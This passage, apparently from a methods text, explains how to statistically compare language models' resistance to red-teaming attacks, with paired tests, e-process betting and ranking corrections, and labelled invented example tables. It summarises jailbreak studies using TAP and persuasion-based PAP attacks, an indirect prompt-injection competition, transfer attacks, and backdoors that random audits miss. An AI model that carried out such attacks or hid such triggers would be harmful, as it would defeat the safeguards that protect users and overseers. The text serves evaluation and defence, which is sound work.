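Models being compared should face the same goals, attacker, limits and judge. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an expanded version of the Fable 5 study discussed earlier, comes close to this design. It tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 goals and counted a success only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, confirmed it. All three models faced TAP and PAP, an attack that rewrites a request once using persuasion techniques. The success rate over both attacks combined was 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1.

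Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models, with a newer attacking model. A stronger attacker may explain part of the increase from 2.7% to 8.2%, so the study describes its results as comparisons of target and attacker pairs. Attacking Fable 5 again with the new attacker, on a random 1,000 of the goals, would show how much of the increase is due to the attacker.

Franco also compares success rates among only the prompts that drew a reply. By this measure, TAP did about equally well against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), while PAP still did better against Opus 4.8 (3.1%, compared with 0.7% for Fable 5). Franco concludes that the models differ in their resistance to persuasion, and that the gap between the overall TAP rates of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 mostly reflects how often each declines to reply. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of TAP's attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. However,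 declining to reply is a form of resistance. A model also probably declines the most obviously harmful requests, so the two TAP percentages are based on different mixtures of requests. A fair comparison keeps every goal in the denominator. If a technical fault unrelated to the request prevented a reply, the tester should repeat the run.

Testers also need to choose model settings before they see the results. They can use the same setting for every model or the default that each model's users get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. The organisers turned off extended reasoning to put the 13 models on equal terms, but left it on for three of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success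 rate, at 8.5%.

The competition showed each participant the models under random names, so nobody could concentrate on a model with a reputation for weakness. Participants could still switch models whenever they liked, and their effort was uneven. The published rates are successes divided by attempts, so they also depend on how long people persisted after failing.

In an automated test, the tester can toss a coin for each goal to decide which model to attack first, then attack the other soon afterwards. An outage or a change in the judge will then affect both models about equally. The tester should hide each model's identity from the judge, and an audit should check the judge's error rates separately for each model.

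### How much the shared goals help

If two models face different random sets of goals, one may get an easier set by luck. Using the same goals removes much of this noise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates and ρ the correlation between the models' outcomes on the same goal. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test:

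N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true success rates are 30% and 20%, the test needs about 290 goals when the outcomes are uncorrelated and about 147 when their correlation is 0.5. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a formula for unpaired data gave a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the formula for paired data.

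Some common calculators can lead users to a sample size that is too small. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028. Multiplying the output of G*Power or R's pwr package by 1 − ρ gives only 515, because these tools base their output on the variance of one model's results instead of the variance of the difference between two models' results.

Even large tests often can't separate similar models. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting them. The count rose to six after accounting for the grouping of questions by subject. Red-teaming collections usually have a few hundred goals, so many published differences between models must be equally uncertain.

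If the tester runs each goal several times, the data are the differences between the two models' average outcomes on each goal.

### When the attacker adapts

An adaptive attacker starts sending the two models different messages as soon as their replies differ. By turn 5 the conversations may have little in common. The comparison is still fair, but it holds the attacker's method fixed rather than its messages.

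A tester who wants to send every model the same messages can record successful attacks and replay them. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack direct if the attacker developed it on the model under test, and a transfer attack if it came from another model. Transfer attacks take little effort and are repeatable, but the results depend on which models the attacks were developed on. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen model and did not work on any closed model. In a test of only those 95 attacks, Qwen would appear to have no defences and every closed model would appear perfectly safe. To compare two models with transfer attacks, the tester can use attacks developed on several models other than those two.

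Later messages in a replayed conversation may also respond to something the new model never wrote. And a low success rate for recorded attacks may be a poor guide to how often adaptive ones succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports success rates of 2% for recorded attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

Alternatively, a tester can put equal effort into tuning an attacker to each model. The invented results below show what can happen when the tester tunes the attacker to only one model.

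| Attacker tuned on | Success against Model 1 | Success against Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 15% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 35% |

Model 1 looks worse by 25 points against the first attacker, but Model 2 looks worse by 15 points against the second. If each model faces the attacker tuned to it, the attack success rates are 40% for Model 1 and 35% for Model 2.

Equal effort means tuning the attacker against each model with the same number of target calls, on practice goals that don't appear in the test, and choosing its final version by the same rule. This doesn't guarantee equally strong attacks, since a method may suit one model better than another. An attacker with a memory also needs a separate copy for each target, or it could use what it learned from its successes on Model 1 against Model 2. Freezing both copies before the test keeps attempts at one goal from affecting attempts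 at the next.

### Three summaries that can disagree

The tester can compare success rates at a preset k, the whole curves, or the average number of turns used. Lindon and Kallus (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference Under Outcome Delay* that a treatment in an online experiment can affect both the outcome and its timing, and that the two effects can go in opposite directions. The same is true of red teaming. The table adds an invented System C to Systems A and B. System C is the same as System B except that half of its goals are soft instead of a fifth.

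| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| ASR@5 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 42.8% |
| ASR@20 | 64.2% | 27.6% | 54.7% |
| Average turns used, limit 20 | 12.8 | 15.9 | 11.2 |

System B is safer than System A at 20 turns by both measures. Systems A and C are harder to rank. The attack succeeds on fewer goals against System C within 20 turns, but it uses fewer turns on average, because its successes come so early.

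The log-rank test compares whole curves. At each turn, it pools the runs still going against both systems and calculates the share that succeeded. If the systems had the same hazard, about that share of each system's runs would succeed. The test adds up the differences between observed and expected successes over all turns.

Suppose the tester makes 100 runs each against Systems A and C. At turn 1 there are about 5 successes against System A and 15 against System C. The expected number is about 10 for each, so there are 5 more successes than expected against System C. By turn 5 the excess is about 12. After that, mostly hard goals remain, and there are about 13 fewer successes than expected against System C over turns 6 to 20. The differences over all 20 turns sum to nearly zero, with a standard error of about 5, so the test will usually find no difference between two systems whose success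 rates differ by 20 points at turn 5. A Cox regression would also give a hazard ratio of about 1.

The test can also give a clear result that misleads some readers. In the same test of Systems A and B, System B would have about 22 fewer successes than expected, which is strong evidence in its favour, but it is weaker against an attacker who sends a single message. The rankings of real attacks and models also reverse as budgets grow, so a log-rank result or hazard ratio should be reported with the two curves.

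For most decisions, the best main result is the difference in ASR at a value of k chosen in advance to match a realistic attacker. The average number of turns is a useful measure of the attacker's effort, but a developer can't work out from a difference of three turns how many more goals the attack would achieve.

### Goals on which only one model fails

Suppose two models each have one run per goal with the same limit of k turns. On some goals the attack succeeds against both models, and on others it succeeds against neither. These goals add equally to both success rates, so the difference in ASR@k depends only on the discordant goals, those on which exactly one model fails:

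difference = (goals on which only Model 1 fails − goals on which only Model 2 fails) / all goals

If the models have the same ASR@k and the tester draws goals at random, a discordant goal is equally likely to be a failure of either model, so the tester can bet on discordant goals as if they were fair coin tosses. To test the hypothesis that Model 1 is no more vulnerable than Model 2, the tester might bet that 70% of discordant goals will be failures of Model 1. Each goal on which only Model 1 fails then multiplies the capital by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and each goal on which only Model 2 fails multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. All other goals leave it unchanged. As before, the tester can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the capital reaches 20, no matter when they check it.

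In an invented test with 20 discordant goals, Model 1 is the one that fails on 15. The capital is

1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵ = 12

which isn't enough, unless the capital had already reached 20 at some earlier point. (Nine failures of Model 1 in a row at the start would have been enough.) A one-sided sign test planned for exactly 20 discordant goals gives p = 0.021 and rejects the hypothesis. With a split of 16 to 4, the capital is 28 and both tests reject. Unlike the sign test, the betting test can also continue from 15 to 5, and two more failures of Model 1 alone would bring the capital to 24.

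In the earlier example, with success rates of 30% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5, Model 1 fails alone on about 15% of goals and Model 2 fails alone on about 5%. The capital would reach 20 after about 125 goals on average.

A tester who doesn't know beforehand which model is weaker needs a bet in each direction. If the models are equal, both null hypotheses are true and each test could raise a false alarm, so the threshold for each becomes 40.

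*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used the same test, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own instructions. The usual rule is to keep any change that raises the score on a small set of questions. In experiments where no large improvement was available, the agent adopted 13 to 21 useless changes per run under this rule and almost none under the betting test. The tasks were school mathematics and science questions, not safety tests. The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so a developer who tests twenty patches that are only as good as the current model should expect up to one false improvement.

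### Why the order of goals matters

The coin-toss argument fails if the order of the goals favors one model. Suppose Model 1 fails only on fraud requests and Model 2 only on an equal number of malware requests. The models have the same success rate, but if the fraud requests come first, the capital passes 20 after nine requests.

Real models have different weak points. Franco found that Opus 4.8 was vulnerable to technical requests such as exploit development, where attacks almost never succeeded against either Fable model. Persuasion often worked against Fable 5.1 on requests about psychological manipulation. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* reports two models that were almost equal on a mathematics benchmark but did well on different questions. Its simulations show that in such cases, methods designed for a stream of random questions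 can certify a difference that doesn't exist. Its own method, BB-EDGE, runs the whole benchmark repeatedly and gives each block of questions an influence proportional to its size. A block can be a multi-turn dialogue, because the method allows any dependence within blocks.

If the tester runs a fixed collection only once, shuffling the goals is enough, provided the tester adjusts the odds as the collection runs out, as in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026). Suppose that after 100 of 200 goals, Model 1 has failed alone on ten more goals than Model 2. For the two models to finish level, Model 2 would have to fail alone on ten more of the remaining goals than Model 1. The fair odds for the next goal therefore shift towards Model 2 failing alone, and even a goal on which both models have the same outcome counts slightly against equality.

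### Showing that a new version is no worse

A test that finds no difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal, because it may have had too few goals to detect one. To show that the models are nearly equal, the tester has to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least that large.

Discordant goals alone can't do this. A split of 10 to 10 could come from 50 goals or 5,000, and only in the second case is the difference in ASR certain to be tiny. The bet must therefore use every goal. Let D be 1 if only the new version fails, −1 if only the old one fails and 0 otherwise. To test the hypothesis that the new version's success rate is at least 5 points higher, the tester can multiply the capital by

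1 + 0.3 × (0.05 − D)

Each goal multiplies the capital by 1.015 if both versions have the same outcome, by 0.715 if only the new version fails, and by 1.315 if only the old version fails. If both versions have a true rate of 20% and each fails alone on 8% of goals, the capital reaches 20 after about 400 goals on average. With a margin of 2 points and a correspondingly smaller bet, it would take roughly 2,400 goals.

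This shows only that the new version isn't much worse. To show the two are equivalent, the tester must also reject the hypothesis that the new version is at least 5 points better. The threshold can stay at 20 for both tests because a claim of equivalence requires both to succeed.

The right margin depends on the old rate. An increase of 5 points may be tolerable if that rate was 40%, but it would more than triple a rate of 2%. BB-EDGE instead uses a margin to pick a winner, which must be better than the other model by more than that amount. If neither model is, the pair is unresolved, which is a weaker conclusion than equivalence.

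### Several values of k

A tester may want to compare two models at 1, 5 and 20 turns. If the tester claims a difference whenever any of the three comparisons shows one, there are three chances of a false alarm. Tripling the threshold from 20 to 60 corrects for this but requires more goals.

Testing in a fixed order avoids the higher threshold. The tester might begin with ASR@20, test ASR@5 only after rejecting the first hypothesis, and test ASR@1 only after rejecting the second. Each test can use a threshold of 20, but the tester must stop at the first hypothesis they fail to reject.

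Showing that Model 1 is weaker at some turn limit takes less evidence than showing at which limit. Suppose the capital from tests of whether Model 1 is weaker is 5 at a limit of one turn, 30 at five turns and 40 at twenty, so none reaches 60. The average of e-processes on the same goals is also an e-process, however closely their results depend on each other, and here the average is 25. The tester can therefore conclude that Model 1 is weaker for at least one of the three limits, but not which one.

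Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* deals with a similar problem involving time limits. It compares four ways of using a language model, such as answering at once or generating several answers first. A response earned credit only if it was correct and arrived before the deadline. Gao replayed the same recorded responses under three deadlines and compared the results with a paired betting test.

The leading method changed with the task and the deadline, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest e-value was 3.675, based on three discordant prompts out of 120. Three discordant prompts could not have produced an e-value of 20, the threshold for a single comparison, because a fair coin-toss bet can at most double the capital each time, and three doublings give 8. Six pairs of methods on four sets of tasks under three deadlines make 72 comparisons, so the threshold for controlling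 errors across all of them was 72 × 20 = 1,440.

The tasks covered mathematics, reasoning, science and grammar, not safety. For red teaming, a turn limit could replace the deadline, and the recorded values of T could replace the replayed responses.

### Ranking many models

Five models form ten pairs, which gives twenty possible claims that one model is better than another. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the capital threshold by the number of claims, raising it from 20 to 400. Because capital grows by multiplication, reaching 400 takes only about twice as many discordant goals as reaching 20.

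*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in a method called SERPANT. A judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and each choice updates a betting test for that pair. The method selects the next pair tournament-style, concentrating on models that are hard to separate. Once it has found that A beats B and B beats C, it can conclude that A beats C. SERPANT controls the probability of making any false claim at every moment, and it can also identify the top few models.

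It was built for human preferences. In a red-teaming version, the tester would attack two models with the same goal, and the one that resisted would win. Goals on which both resist or both fail would be uninformative, and with strong models those could be the great majority.

BB-EDGE uses a correction called e-Holm that becomes less strict as evidence accumulates. Three models give six possible claims. If five of the tests have no capital left, the sixth needs a capital of 120, the same as under Bonferroni. If two of the other five have passed 20 and the remaining three have no capital left, the sixth needs 80.

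Khosravi and Huo go further by using the fact that the claims must be consistent with each other. Their method lists every possible ranking of the models, including ties, eliminates those that the evidence contradicts, and reports only what the remaining rankings have in common. In a simulation with six equally good models and 200 looks at the results, ordinary rank intervals produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the new method.

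Ranking real models took a lot of data. Halfway through MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the method had established half of the true differences among the top twenty models, and on the smaller ARC-Challenge it had established practically none. A tester with a narrower question can stop earlier. Finding the top three of 395 models took only 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation, because the method dropped most models almost immediately. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and most red-teaming collections are much smaller.

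These corrections don't account for models that the developer never reports. If a company tests twenty private versions and publishes only the lowest attack success rate, that rate will probably be too low, even if the company never stopped a test early.

### Detecting a change after an update

Developers often update a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and an outside auditor may not know that an update has happened. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, present a test for this situation. Both versions respond to the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each response a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches, looks for a function φ of the score that separates the two versions. For each new prompt, with scores b for the old version and b′ for the new one, the capital is multiplied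 by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. Because φ can take many shapes, the test can detect a change in the spread of scores even if the average stays the same.

Unlike SERPANT, Deadline-Valid Replay and the test in *PACE*, this method has results on safety data. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages and measured the toxicity of their responses. With up to 2,000 prompts and the tolerance for change set to zero, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. When both sets of responses came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. In a separate translation experiment, it distinguished two models in nearly every trial after 100 prompts.

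The auditor can set ε by measuring how much the scores change for harmless reasons. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings and got a distance of 0.0038. With ε set to that value, the test still detected all five versions that they had trained further on sets of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and that had become more toxic on average.

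An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but the change may be an improvement. The translation test raised an alarm because the second model was better. The test can also miss a change that affects only rare inputs, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase activates, because random prompts are unlikely to include those inputs.

The toxicity prompts were single messages with no attacker. For a multi-turn audit, the score could be the number of turns used divided by the turn limit, with a separate value for runs that never succeeded. The test could then detect a difference like the one between Systems A and C, which the log-rank test misses. The auditor would still need the success rates at the relevant k to decide whether the update made attacks easier.
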